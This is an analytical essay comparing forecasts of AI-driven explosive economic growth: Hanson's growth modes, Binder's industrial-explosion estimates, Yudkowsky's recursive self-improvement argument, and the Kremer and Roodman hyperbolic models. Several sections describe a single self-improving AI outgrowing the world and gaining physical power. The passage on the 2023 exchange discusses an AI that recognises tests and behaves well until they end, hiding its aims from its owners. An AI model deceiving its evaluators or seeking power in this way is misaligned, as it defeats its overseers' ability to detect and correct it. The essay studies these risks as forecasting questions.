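Capital appears instantly in Hanson's model, so the model cannot show whether factories, power stations and robots could multiply this quickly. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026), a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, asked how fast American industry could copy itself if someone built artificial general intelligence (AGI) but technology otherwise stood still. AGI here means AI that can do the work people do at a competitive cost.

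He used government input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. A steel mill needs ore, power and machinery, and the makers of machinery need steel. For a single industry that makes everything, including itself, the fastest possible growth rate would be

(1 − inputs used up − replacement of worn-out capital) / capital needed

with each quantity measured per unit of yearly output. For hundreds of industries the same calculation uses matrices, and its answer includes the mix of industries that grows fastest. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out the method. That mix contains far more machinery and metal than today's economy, and far fewer consumer goods and services.

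Robots and chips are a small part of the cost. A $30,000 robot that replaces $30-an-hour labour around the clock pays for itself in six weeks. Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1*, which gives the calculation in detail, also includes the cost of computing. It assumes that a server costing $425,000, with its building and power supply, could replace more than a hundred workers. That assumption relies on an estimate of the brain's computing power, which has a plausible range of four orders of magnitude. But if both the robots and the computing cost ten times as much, the economy would still double in just over two years with factories working at their present intensity.

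| Assumptions | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| Hanson's growth model, basic version | 18 months |
| Binder: today's methods, all output reinvested | 9 to 14 months |
| The same, with people consuming part of the output | 1.2 to 2.2 years |
| Existing and older methods, chosen to suit very cheap labour | 4 to 8 months |

The last row comes from *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 3*. Industry has spent decades replacing workers with expensive machinery, which makes sense when wages are high but slows the growth of an economy that has to copy its own machinery. Binder calculates that if labour were free, an economy using 1947 methods could grow more than twice as fast as one using 2017 methods. Automated firms could also do without offices and build cheaper equipment that wears out sooner. Binder is less sure how much some of these changes would add to growth.

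Binder's growth speeds are close to Hanson's but have a different cause. Binder assumes that computing gets no cheaper, and under that assumption Hanson's economy would barely accelerate. The input-output tables Binder uses imply constant returns, so doubling the factories, machines and materials doubles output, whereas Hanson assumed it would multiply output by only about 1.7. The true returns depend partly on how soon inputs that nobody can manufacture, such as land and good ore, become scarce.

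In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) model growth with both constant and increasing returns. With constant returns, growth exceeds 30% a year if an AI that replaces one worker costs less than $150,000 × s^(10/7), where s is the share of output that people save. They estimated the cost at $15,000, so saving 20% would be enough. In the model with increasing returns, investment in research also improves technology. Growth then keeps accelerating if the exponents on all the inputs the economy can reproduce add up to more than about 0.68, and the supposedly conservative figure from Hanson's 2001 model is 0.77. Erdil and Besiroglu still give only about even odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century, because regulation or a shortage of land, energy or capital might prevent it.

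All these figures describe an economy already arranged for rapid copying, but Binder expects today's economy to need several years to double its overall production after AGI arrives, because it has few robots and few of the machine tools for making them. Electricity generation would take about four years to double and another two to double again.

*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), written for the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the world made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. A new factory takes six to nine months to build in China if money is not a constraint, and usually two years or more in the West. Current supplies of precision gearboxes for robot joints would limit production to about 500,000 humanoids a year. If capable robots created huge demand at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think makers could plausibly reach 5 to 10 million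 a year by the end of 2030. At Binder's rate of about four workers per robot, 10 million robots would add the labour of 40 million people, compared with the billions who do physical work. These estimates assume that people run the factories. Robots that help build other robots would speed up production, but only after the first few waves.

A start this slow is hard to reconcile with Hanson's estimate that the economy would double annually within three years of the first noticeable change. The million-fold growth he projects within two more years looks out of reach with existing methods. Even at Binder's fastest doubling time of four months, two years allow only six doublings, or 64-fold growth.

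### Construction, energy and materials

Hanson had warned in 1998 that people who expected the economy to keep pace with computers were forgetting physical processes that take time. Construction is the clearest example. Suppose that capital produces output at a rate r, measured as a multiple of its own value per year, and that each new unit takes a time τ to come into use. Part 3 of Binder's series shows that the growth rate λ then satisfies

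λ = r × e^(−λτ)

Growth is close to r when τ is short compared with the doubling time, but when τ is long, even a large rise in r hardly speeds up growth, because most of the time is spent waiting. We can put Hanson's forecast into this formula to find how quickly capital would have to produce its own value.

| Delay before new capital is in use | To double every month | To double every week |
|---|---|---|
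| None | 44 days | 10 days |
| One week | 37 days | 5 days |
| One month | 22 days | 12 hours |
| Three months | 5.5 days | under 2 minutes |

Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days, and Binder thinks robot crews working day and night could build factories in three to six months. Since materials arrive throughout construction, he puts the average delay at two or three months. An economy that depends on such buildings could conceivably double in a few months, but it could not double weekly unless it no longer needed them. The formula treats all capital alike. Much equipment would come into use sooner, but buildings and other structures make up about half of the capital in Binder's calculation.

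Energy also limits growth, because an economy cannot grow faster than its power supply can return the energy used to build it. In *Energy and Growth*, Lemoine (2025) argues that only a manufactured source such as solar panels can sustain growth in the long run, and only if it returns enough energy or if robots build it from robots and energy. In *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 4*, Binder calculates that the power industry of an electrified economy using today's solar farms would take 1.6 years to replace itself. This would limit the whole economy to doubling about every 17 months.

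Today's panels last for decades, though, and a fast-growing economy would have little use for panels that last that long. Binder sketched a thin, light solar system that needs to last only one year. He calculates that it could double in ten days to a month, even counting storage, long power lines and the factories to make it all. The design needs decades of engineering advances, including a type of solar cell that nobody yet makes at scale. If it works, energy would not rule out Hanson's forecast. But in the model of today's industry, doubling would still take five or six months even if energy were free, because machine tools and steel would become the constraint.

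Chip and robot production may be harder to speed up because it needs long supply chains and advanced factories. A commenter on Part 1 expected the most advanced chips to be the main bottleneck. Binder replied that they are a small part of the capital required, but acknowledged that he had not studied them in detail and that his broad categories might hide the problem. *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a blog post by an investor, also expects that once robots can do general labour, the remaining limits will be more like energy than human work.

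Raw materials matter less at first. Poorer ores would require two or three times as much capital for metals like copper and nickel, but Binder finds that this would barely slow growth because mining is only about 1% of output. Oil is the exception, because expanding the capital stock fourfold would use up most of what remains.

Over more doublings, the size of the planet limits growth. By Binder's figures, solar panels on all the world's land would supply about 330 times as much power as the world now uses, which is a little over eight doublings. In a growth mode with a one-month doubling time, the economy would reach that limit in less than nine months, unless it produced much more with each unit of energy.

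### From brain emulations to trained models

Hanson expected the machine workers to be whole brain emulations. In 2008 he thought the best chance of human-level machine intelligence within a century was to copy a brain rather than try to understand the mind. Engineers would scan a brain in enough detail to record every part of every neuron, then emulate it with models of how each type of part responds to signals. He thought scanners and computers might be good enough in a few decades, though the models could take longer. The first emulation might cost many billions of dollars, its first copy millions, and the millionth copy a few thousand or less.

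Trained models, neural networks that learn from large quantities of data, now do a growing amount of mental work. Hanson wrongly expected emulations to do it, but most of his mechanism does not depend on them, and his growth model treats emulation as only one possible route to machine intelligence. A company can copy a trained model as easily as an emulation, and his idea of training a few workers intensively and then copying the best describes current practice quite well. Binder reports that the cost of a given level of AI ability falls rapidly every year, so the second reason for faster growth still applies. The third reason requires only heavy use and investment.

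The plateau is doubtful for trained models, because their abilities are much more uneven than an emulation's. An emulation would have roughly the abilities of the person it copied, so it would become competitive at a vast range of jobs at about the same time. Binder wrote in August 2026 that researchers at the leading AI companies had largely stopped writing their own code, yet his attempts to automate his own job had failed. In Hanson's landscape, this looks like water reaching some jobs long before others. People in the remaining jobs could see their wages rise for years, and the economy might speed up more gradually than if machines became competitive at many jobs at once.

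Binder thinks the last few tasks would matter less than this suggests. He argues that if people still had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could move to it, and production could grow 20-fold before labour ran short.

Trained models also need bodies for physical work. Hanson assumed that an emulation in a well-built android could do anything the person it was copied from could do. Binder makes a similar claim about AGI, arguing that a system able to do every remote job would already have the spatial reasoning and real-time control to operate a robot. There is little evidence for this so far. Denain and Rivière found that most buyers of humanoid robots wanted them for research or marketing, because few of the robots could do much useful work.

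Emulations now look unlikely to arrive first. In *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, Binder concludes that they could help reduce the dangers of AI mainly if a worldwide moratorium on AI gave emulation time to mature, which he doubts will happen. The shift from emulations to trained models makes it harder to leave self-improvement out of the argument. Copying a brain that nobody understands gives engineers little help in designing a better one, whereas trained models already write much of the software that AI companies use to develop new models.

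## The rival forecast that one AI system outgrows the world

Hanson's economy speeds up because firms can make machine workers cheaply and in any number. In Yudkowsky's forecast, a machine also improves its own design, which makes it better at finding the next improvement. He thought this loop, recursive self-improvement, could let a single system overtake everyone else combined, and he doubted that past growth rates could be used to predict its speed.

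### An optimiser that redesigns itself

Yudkowsky set out the argument in June 2008, in *Optimization and the Singularity*. He started from the idea of an optimiser, any process that finds rare good designs among a vast number of useless ones. If someone jumbled the parts of a car at random, the result would almost certainly not even roll. Natural selection and human engineers both find arrangements that work, although natural selection is blind and takes hundreds of generations to do anything.

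For most of history, optimisers have improved their products but not themselves. Natural selection produced cats and butterflies, but it still works by mutation, reproduction and death, a process much simpler than the animals it produced. Very occasionally a product changed the process, as when sex let natural selection combine useful genes from different parents. Yudkowsky thought evolution went faster afterwards. Human invention follows much the same pattern. Each discovery opens the way to others, but the discoverers have the same kind of brain as the first farmers. Writing and science help people think, but they depend on a human brain, and Yudkowsky considered their effect on it shallow.

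Growth has accelerated for billions of years even though the optimisers behind it hardly changed. An AI that understood its own program well enough to rewrite it would no longer be limited by a nearly fixed optimiser, because any improvement it made to its design would also make it better at finding further improvements.

A weak AI would gain nothing from this freedom. When Hanson and Yudkowsky debated the question in November 2008, Yudkowsky predicted that self-improvement would explode if the AI was above some threshold and level off if it wasn't. He thought that only a narrow range of conditions would give a smooth, slow rise. One of his test cases was the optimising compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster. A compiler run on its own code will work faster, but it will still find only the same improvements, so a second run adds nothing. An explosion requires each round to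 make the AI better at finding improvements, by enough to sustain the next round.

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky 2013) compares this requirement to the condition for a nuclear chain reaction. In the first reactor, in 1942, each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones, and the reaction doubled every two minutes. It was that slow only because a few of the neutrons came out late. Without that delay, the same multiplication would have doubled the reaction every tenth of a second. How fast an AI improves likewise depends on how much it gains from each improvement and how soon it can use that gain. A new chip factory takes years to build, but an AI might rewrite its code or rent more computers within hours.

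With returns below one, self-improvement dies out. With returns slightly above one, growth resembles that of the present economy, where millions of people reinvest what they produce. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson, though Hanson had not confirmed it. With returns well above one and short delays, the first AI to pass the threshold outgrows everyone else.

Yudkowsky expected such high returns partly because human brains are only about four times as large as those of chimpanzees, yet humans get far more than four times as much done. Evolution also doesn't seem to have needed ten times as long for each successive step towards the human brain. He also argued that nothing in physics prevents a mind from running a million times faster than a brain, which would let it do a year's thinking in 31 seconds. Better design can also matter more than better hardware. The chess program Deep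 Rybka 3 was rated about 500 points higher than Deep Blue, the machine that beat Garry Kasparov, while using a fifth of the computing power.

Yudkowsky concluded that adding more minds helps least, that larger or faster minds help more, and that better-designed minds help most. Hanson's growth model counted only the number of machine workers, so Yudkowsky thought its forecasts were bound to be too low. Hanson replied that he could leave a factor out of a model without considering it negligible. The evidence from evolution is the weakest part of Yudkowsky's case. It suggests that improving brains did not become sharply harder for natural selection on the way to the human brain, but engineers starting from a human-level AI would use different methods and search among different designs.

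Hanson's human precedent was the engineer Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that a team should build computer tools, use them to build better tools, and keep going. His group demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968, years ahead of everyone else. But Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Its tools had not made it radically productive, even at making tools. Hanson argued that this was because useful tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community. Yudkowsky found the comparison astonishing because Engelbart's tools never changed the brains of the people who used them, so in Yudkowsky's terms the optimiser had stayed the same. The case shows that a feedback loop is not enough to cause an explosion, but it is little evidence about a loop that includes the designer's own mind.

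In Yudkowsky's typical scenario, the explosion begins in a project run by a company, a hedge fund, a university or a government. The AI improves itself for a period that might be seconds or years. Eventually it works out how proteins fold, orders custom-made proteins from laboratories by email, and uses them to build molecular factories. But in 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold, a specialised program, largely solved the problem of predicting protein structures without improving itself, so protein folding turned out to be a poor marker of such power. The scenario could still hold if the AI gained physical power another way, but AlphaFold shows how easily its details can be wrong.

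### From human level to the whole of civilisation

The philosopher Nick Bostrom divided the same ascent into stages in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). At the human baseline, one system can do roughly what an ordinary adult can. At the crossover point, the system starts to contribute more to its own improvement than everyone outside it does. Later it matches the combined intellectual ability of humanity, and after that it far exceeds it. Bostrom expressed the speed of the ascent as a ratio:

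rate of improvement = effort applied / difficulty of each further gain

Before the crossover, the effort to improve the system comes mostly from people, and it grows only as fast as they can add money and staff. After the crossover, each gain in the system's intelligence adds to that effort.

Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, reports what this can imply. In Bostrom's model, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. A simple equation reproduces these figures. Let I be the system's intelligence, starting at 1, and let t be the time in months. Then

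dI/dt = (ln 2 / 18) × I × (1 + I)

The 1 in the bracket represents outsiders' effort, which alone would double the system's intelligence every 18 months. The I beside it represents the system's own effort, which initially equals the outsiders' effort, so the calculation begins at the crossover point. The I outside the bracket means that each unit of intelligence gets easier to add as the system gets smarter.

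Changing only that last assumption transforms the result.

| As intelligence grows, each further unit takes | Intelligence doubles in | Grows a thousandfold in |
|---|---|---|
| Proportionally less effort (Bostrom's figures) | 7.5 months | just under 18 months |
| The same effort | 10.5 months | 13 years |
| Proportionally more effort | 15 months | about 2,100 years |

Each of the three systems redesigns itself and contributes half of the effort at the start. Recursive self-improvement alone therefore does little to determine the outcome, which depends on how quickly improvements get harder to find.

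Thorstad argues that improvements nearly always get harder to make. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s, and fewer than one per billion in the 2000s. Computer chips kept improving at a steady rate between 1971 and 2014, but only because companies increased their research enough to offset an 18-fold fall in research productivity. He also warns against assuming that fast growth will last. A well-known model from 1960 predicted that the world's population would reach infinity in 2026, but demographers now expect it to level off at around 11 billion.

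The evidence from chips is less damaging to Yudkowsky than it looks. He imagined chip researchers who are themselves programs running on the latest chips. If human researchers double computing speed in 18 months, the programs would need 18 months for the first doubling, 9 for the next, then 4.5, and would reach infinite speed after 36 months. Research productivity fell 18-fold over 43 years, so at one doubling every two years, each doubling took about 14% more research than the one before. But the programs would become 100% faster with each doubling, so the extra research would only delay infinite speed from 36 months to about 42.

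Yudkowsky didn't believe the infinite result either, and used the calculation only as a hint that progress would speed up. The calculation's more serious fault is that thinking is its only input. Chip research also needs factories, experiments and money, which wouldn't arrive faster just because researchers thought faster. Drug research looks like a harder case for his argument, because its productivity fell more than forty-fold in about fifty years and much of the work is waiting to see what happens to patients.

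### The two forecasts side by side

| | Growth-mode transition (Hanson) | Local intelligence explosion (Yudkowsky) |
|---|---|---|
| What grows | The output of the economy | One system's ability to solve problems, and then its physical power |
| Where | Across many firms and countries | Inside one project |
| Starting share | The whole world economy, with machine labour at first a small part of it | A tiny share of the world's resources |
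| How fast | Output comes to double every week to month | The system outmatches the world within days to a few years, at no predictable rate |
| Warning | A few years at most | Possibly none |
| Who gains | Owners of machines, land and firms, with the leaders gaining most | Whoever or whatever the AI's goals favour |

The last row explains much of why the dispute is so intense. In Hanson's forecast, a badly designed AI is one competitor among many, whereas in Yudkowsky's, a single AI's goals could determine what happens to everyone, for good or ill.

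Hanson put the odds of a sudden takeover by one AI below 1% and attributed odds above 10% to Yudkowsky. Both estimates were for a hand-coded AI rather than a brain emulation. The trained models that companies now build are neither, though Yudkowsky's argument requires only a system that can improve itself.

Hanson was much less sure of his own series, giving it a 25 to 50% chance of failing. Together, his figures imply that if the series did fail, the chance of a sudden takeover by one AI would be less than one in 25. Growth might instead stay as it is or rise by a smaller factor, so evidence against the growth modes is not automatically evidence for Yudkowsky's forecast.

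### Whether a trend survives a change in its cause

Yudkowsky accepted the outside view, which predicts from similar past cases, for problems whose causes stay the same. For example, people predict when they will finish their Christmas shopping more accurately by recalling when they finished last year than by planning the trips in detail, which makes them too optimistic. When the causes are new, he thought the best available method was a weak inside view, which draws loose conclusions about direction from the causes at work. He could conclude this way that progress would speed up, but not by how much.

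In 2013 Yudkowsky supported this with an argument from economics. Inflation and unemployment had tended to move in opposite directions, so the American central bank accepted more inflation to try to get more jobs. Employers and workers came to expect the inflation, and the relation broke down. The economist Robert Lucas concluded in 1976 that if a new policy may change the behaviour behind a pattern, a forecast has to rest on something deeper than the pattern. Yudkowsky thought the same was true of growth rates. Human brains of nearly constant design produced all the growth of the farming and industrial eras, so we cannot infer from it what much faster or better minds would do.

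He especially disliked the idea that the next big invention, whatever it was, would bring a doubling time of about a month. He could well believe in a doubling time of about seven years if the invention were a series of drugs that each added five points to people's IQ. But a month seemed far too slow to him for an AI that rewrote itself and thought millions of times faster than people.

Hanson answered the same day, in *Eliezer’s Meta-Level Determinism*, that his estimate was unconditional. It averaged over the inventions that might come next, and he agreed that different inventions might bring different rates. This defence is sound when the next invention is unknown, but it weakens as it becomes clearer what that invention will be. Someone who expects an AI should use the estimate for AI, and Hanson himself had named machine intelligence as the likely cause that same year. His growth model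 of machine labour, which starts from that cause, gave 18 months in its basic version.

The two also disagreed about which concepts to trust. Hanson preferred those of growth economics because thousands of researchers had spent decades applying them to real cases. Yudkowsky had developed his own concepts of optimisation, which few other people had used. Hanson denied that he was relying on a superficial similarity between AI and farming. He argued that whether two things are similar depends on the purpose of the comparison. A hammer is similar to a mask for someone decorating a wall, but not for someone working out how much it adds to the weight of a toolbox. For predicting the growth of a large system with many abilities, he thought the relevant similarity was in how such systems had grown before.

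Yudkowsky replied that putting brains, farming, industry and self-improving AI into one category largely settles the argument in advance. Other people choose other categories. The inventor Ray Kurzweil compared the arrival of superhuman AI to the steady improvement of computer chips, and one online critic compared it to earlier beliefs in the coming of a new world, none of which had come true. Yudkowsky complained that he did not know how to settle a dispute over categories, whereas people who propose different causes can at least check them against evidence. He admitted that they often disagree about which causes are obvious. In a reply to Yudkowsky's post *Outside View as Conversation-Halter*, Hanson agreed that inside and outside views lie on a continuum, and said his case had never rested on the last three jumps alone.

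Hanson made his most careful statement of that case in *Foom Debate, Again*. He claimed only that past transitions provide a weak prior, a starting estimate that better evidence may override, and not that every speed-up must have the same causes or arrive on schedule. He wrote that dozens of factors have come and gone in the last few million years, but growth has risen suddenly and lastingly only three times. In his view, AIs able to change their own design would be one more factor, and would be unlikely to cause an explosion unless economists have reason to think that factor unusually powerful.

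This is a fair argument for caution, but it does not by itself produce a figure as low as 1%. If there were fifty such factors, three successes would give each a 6% chance of speeding up growth. The count is arbitrary, since anyone can divide history into more factors or fewer. To get from that chance to the chance of a sudden takeover by one AI, Hanson also needed his observation that each transition had spread its gains more widely than the last, which depends on how easily innovations leak to rivals. The economists' tests mostly concern the industrial economy of the last two centuries, so they support his use of growth theory more than his belief that a new growth mode must resemble the old ones.

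### What two or three transitions can support

The weakness of the prior can be put in numbers. Suppose that each speed-up is a random draw from the same bell curve on a logarithmic scale, so that tenfold and a thousandfold lie equally far from a hundredfold. Standard statistics then gives a range that should contain the next speed-up 95% of the time. Using Hanson's own estimates of past speed-ups, from the version of his model in which industry doubles every 6.3 years:

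| Past speed-ups used | 95% range for the next one | Next doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| To farming (250-fold) and to industry (145-fold) | 0.5-fold to 76,000-fold | 43 minutes to 13 years |
| The same two, plus brain growth to hunting (150-fold) | 39-fold to 800-fold | 3 days to 2 months |

With two cases, the range includes both a slowdown and growth as fast as any believer in an intelligence explosion expects. Almost all of the narrowing comes from the third case, which compares the size of animal brains with the output of human hunters. Even the narrower range depends on the assumption that the next speed-up comes from the same bell curve as the earlier ones, which Yudkowsky denied.

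Holtz, in *All of Brian Holtz's Comments + Replies*, questioned whether two transitions make a series. He suspected that people call them phase shifts to convince themselves that some simple law lies underneath. Ege Erdil replied that we can't simply assume present growth will continue either, and that any forecast needs some model of how often such changes happen. Both are right, so the past transitions show only that large, lasting rises in the growth rate of the whole economy are possible but rare. A commenter on *Phase transitions and AGI* reasonably concluded that evidence from AI itself could easily outweigh such a thin record in forecasting when the next transition will come.

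Yudkowsky had no more precedents to draw on. He compared self-improving AI only to the first molecule that copied itself and, less closely, to the human brain. In *Surprised by Brains* he imagined a sceptic at the dawn of humanity who points out that animal brains have existed for hundreds of millions of years without transforming the world, and wrongly concludes that they never will. The dialogue shows that a lack of precedent can't rule out an explosion, but it doesn't show that one is likely, because Yudkowsky already knew how his example ended. Anyone could write the same dialogue about an invention that came to nothing.

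### Writing, science and the speed-ups that did happen

Hanson also tried to test Yudkowsky's theory against history. He reasoned that if changes to the optimiser matter most, the largest speed-ups should have come with natural selection and human culture. Smaller ones should have come with cells and sex in biology and with writing and science in human history, and everything else should have mattered less.

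The historical record fits this ranking badly. The transitions to humans, farming and industry raised growth by similar factors, although the theory seems to imply that the first should be by far the largest. Writing appeared in the farming era, but few people could write, and what they wrote did little to improve crops. Hanson thought it much more plausible that farming led to writing than the reverse. Scientific thinking had appeared in many times and places without starting an industrial revolution, so he credited the Industrial Revolution to networks of specialists instead. The fossil record also fits badly, since perhaps only two of its five main events, from the first cells to the first multicellular animals, were changes in how evolution works.

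Yudkowsky protested that Hanson had read too much into a remark about epochs. He admitted that he had not thought of farming when he listed major innovations. In hindsight, he suggested that farming mattered because it fed many more brains and let some people specialise, and that people in cities then invented writing. He had also never claimed that only changes to the optimiser count. The first animals with specialised cells, for example, opened up a huge range of new designs without altering natural selection.

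More fundamentally, he was trying to measure how fast an optimiser finds improvements, which may not show up in growth figures. Suppose a new kind of wolf hunts 20% better but uses 10% more energy. If the supply of rabbits is fixed, natural selection has produced a better wolf, but the number of wolves falls. Similarly, better weapons might not increase the human population.

A reader of *[SEQ RERUN] Eliezer's Meta-Level Determinism*, a later discussion of Hanson's post, suggested that deep changes take a long time to affect output. If so, writing could be a remote cause of the industrial revolution, but not of farming, which began thousands of years before the earliest known writing.

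If these replies are right, a change to the optimiser may appear in the historical record late or not at all, and other changes may matter just as much. History can then hardly count against the theory, but it cannot support it either. Hanson asked why, if such changes did not cause the past speed-ups, we should expect one to cause the next. Yudkowsky answered that history contains almost no case of an optimiser redesigning itself throughout, so the past shows only what growth looks like without recursion. This answer is consistent, but it means his forecast rests on the returns to self-improvement, which no one in 2008 could measure.

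### The 2023 exchange

In 2023 Hanson wrote that some time in the next few centuries the economy would probably enter a transition lasting roughly a decade, after which it might double every few months or faster. Another such transition might follow within a year or two. He thought AI was the most likely cause. In his earlier forecast, in 2008, he had allowed at most a few years for the transition, rather than a decade.

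*Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a reply published on LessWrong, asked what rule of inference justifies going from the old trend to the new forecast. If someone asked whether a 100-megaton bomb dropped on New York would wipe out humanity, nobody would object that extinction within minutes is implausible because economic transitions take decades. People would first work out what the bomb would do, then decide whether economic history is relevant. So a forecaster needs to understand causes to know when a trend applies. By this argument, the outside view's success at predicting project delays shows only that it corrects a known bias towards optimism, not that extrapolation is a general source of knowledge.

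Hanson replied in the comments that his critic called his way of estimating rates arbitrary but offered no alternative. The critic answered that the space of possible AIs must contain fairly simple designs able to plan their way to almost any outcome, and asked why the path to the first of them should be long. The bomb example does show that a trend alone doesn't determine what it applies to. But Hanson's complaint is still valid, because the critic gave no rate of improvement for an AI and had no calculation comparable to those physicists can make of a bomb's energy and area of damage.

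They also disagreed about safety. Hanson thought a decade of the ordinary testing done on large computer systems was plenty to reveal an AI whose behaviour did not match its owners' aims. One commenter objected that developers had no good way to tell which abilities were dangerous and no mechanism to halt training when a model acquired them, and that most software is sold full of bugs anyway. Another commenter, apparently Hanson, said that firms watch their revenue closely and would investigate if customers began to leave. The first commenter did not expect an AI planning a takeover to annoy customers beforehand.

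The length of the transition is a poor guide to the time available for testing. Even in the gentle transition that Hanson sketched in 2004, most of the acceleration came at the end, so AI systems would presumably be changing much faster by then than at the beginning. A testing period that was long enough in the first year might span several generations of AI in the last. Faster machines could do some of the testing, which would help with faults that show up in ordinary use.

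Hidden aims are a harder problem. Hanson objected that his critics used the AI's superior intelligence to explain why its owners would miss its early growth, when it would not yet have that intelligence. He is right that an AI has to be capable before it can outwit its testers, but it need not be more capable than the rest of the world combined. It only has to recognise a test and behave well until it ends, and a system could learn to do that during a slow transition as well as a fast one.

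## Whether history shows separate modes or continuous acceleration

Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed that growth had jumped in the past but disagreed about why. Several economists and forecasters doubt that it jumped at all. They think growth has been speeding up throughout history for one main reason, and that farming and industry were only fast stretches of that acceleration. If so, Hanson had no series of transitions to extrapolate. Their view leads to a forecast about as dramatic as his, but the economy would take longer to get there.

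### More people, more ideas

Any number of people can use an idea at once, unlike a field or a tool. Inventing a better plough takes the same effort whether a hundred farmers adopt it or a million do. A larger population therefore benefits more from each invention, and it also has more potential inventors.

*Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer 1993) turned this into a model with two assumptions. The first is that everyone has the same chance of inventing something, so technology improves at a percentage rate proportional to the number of people. The second is that, for most of history, better technology let the population grow until income per person fell back to its old level, so population grew in step with technology. Under these assumptions, when the population doubles, its growth rate doubles too.

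Roodman uses a more general equation:

growth rate = s × y^B

Here y is population or world product, s is a constant, and B measures how strongly growth responds to size. If B is zero, growth is exponential, as it is within one of Hanson's modes. Kremer's simple model has a B of 1. Any B above zero gives hyperbolic growth, and solving the equation shows when it reaches infinity:

y = [s × B × (T − t)]^(−1/B)

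where t is the present date and T the date of infinity. The growth rate at any moment is then 1/[B × (T − t)], so

time left = 1 / (B × current growth rate)

With B at 0.5 and growth at 1% a year, 200 years remain. By the time growth reaches 2%, only 100 remain.

Nobody in this debate expects infinite output. The equation treats growth as continuous and assumes that every gain takes effect at once, whereas real inventions take time to spread. *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (2024) derives hyperbolic population growth from a model of new combinations, and notes that a version with separate steps never reaches infinity. That version would still reach enormous numbers. Roodman takes the equation's prediction of infinite output by a particular date as a sign that it leaves out something that will eventually matter, such as natural resources.

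### Kremer's evidence

Kremer compared population with its growth rate over 37 periods between one million BC and 1990. Each additional billion people was associated with about half a percentage point more annual growth. Growth was near zero when population was near zero, as his model requires. When he estimated the exponent B from the data, he got 1.03.

He also found a natural experiment. After the last ice age, around 10,000 BC, rising seas cut the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island off from the Old World and from one another. If population drives invention, the larger regions should have developed technology faster.

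| Region | Land (million km²) | People around 1500 | People per km² | Kremer's model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 407 million | 4.85 | 4.85 (used to set the model) |
| Americas | 38 | 14 million | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 200,000 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 1,200–5,000 | 0.018–0.074 | 0.031 |
| Flinders Island | 0.0068 | 0 | 0 | – |

Technology followed the same order. The Americas had cities and elaborate calendars, while Tasmanians lacked even the mainland's boomerangs and stone tools with handles. The people of Flinders Island died out about 4,000 years after the sea isolated them. The four inhabited regions would fall into this order by chance one time in 24.

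The comparison between regions is still good evidence that larger populations invent more, although the model is wrong about the Americas by a factor of six and the regions differed in climate and crops as well as size. But it isn't evidence that growth accelerates continuously rather than through separate modes. Hanson had suggested that a larger economy makes more attempts at a new growth mode and so finds one sooner, which would also have brought farming to the Old World and the Americas before Australia.

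### Roodman's model

Roodman wanted to model world product instead of population, and to allow for accidents such as plagues and wars. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020) explains his method for general readers. He multiplied population estimates by Maddison's income figures, assuming $400 a year per person in 10,000 BC. He left out De Long's fourfold allowance for new kinds of goods. His series rises from $1.6 billion in 10,000 BC to $73.6 trillion in 2019, in 1990 dollars.

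In Roodman's model, growth follows the equation above, plus a random shock at every moment. The shocks carry forward, so a plague that shrinks the economy also slows its later growth. Fitting the model to the data gave a B of 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. Roodman then ran thousands of simulated histories from 10,000 BC. Actual world product mostly stayed between the 40th and 60th percentiles of these runs, but the timing of the take-off varied widely. Of twenty runs he plotted, one exploded by 3000 BC and others still had not by AD 5000.

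Starting from 2019, the median run of Roodman's model reached infinity in 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. The chance of never reaching infinity was 1 in 10^69 if the model is right, which Roodman did not believe.

Others have calculated such dates too. The cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues built the 1960 model in which population reaches infinity in 2026. They gave the day as Friday 13 November, apparently in jest. In *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, Johansen and Sornette calculated their date from population, economic and financial data. They interpreted it as the sign of an abrupt change to a new regime, and thought this change had already begun when population growth peaked around 1970.

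| Fit | Data end in | Formula reaches infinity in |
|---|---|---|
| Von Foerster, population | 1958 | November 2026 |
| Hanson's best hyperbola, world product | 2000 | 2004 |
| Roodman's model, De Long's world product | 2000 | 2022 |
| Roodman's model, his own series | 2000 | 2031 |
| Roodman's model, his own series | 2019 | 2047 |
| Johansen and Sornette, several series | about 2000 | 2042–2062 |

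Three of these dates, 2004, 2022 and 13 November 2026, had passed by December 2026. Adding 19 years of data moved Roodman's predicted date for the explosion 16 years later, so the date has receded almost as fast as time has passed.

If the formula's date were 21 years away in 2026, the formula would put current growth at between 8% and 9% a year. The IMF expects 3.0% to 3.1%, so the formula misses by more than the CES version of Hanson's model, which predicted 5.9%. Applied to actual growth, the formula puts the date about 59 years away, around 2085, and that date will also move later unless growth starts to rise.

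Roodman looked for such failures. For each date, he fitted the model only to earlier data and checked where the next observation fell among the simulated outcomes. The observations should have scattered evenly, but those for 1820, 1870 and 1913 were all above the 90th percentile, and the four since 1990 were all low. He concluded that nineteenth-century growth had probably broken with the past, and that growth since then has been slower and steadier than the model predicts. Hanson's account of industry as a separate mode would also predict a sharp rise followed by steady growth.

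### The missing people

The continuous view can explain the slowdown through the fuller version of Kremer's model, in which people eventually become rich enough to have fewer children. The feedback loop then breaks because more output no longer leads to more people. World population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and had halved by 2020. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* leaves open whether growth used to rise with the size of the economy or with the number of people. If it rose with the number of people, a long slowdown is likely unless machines can replace human labour.

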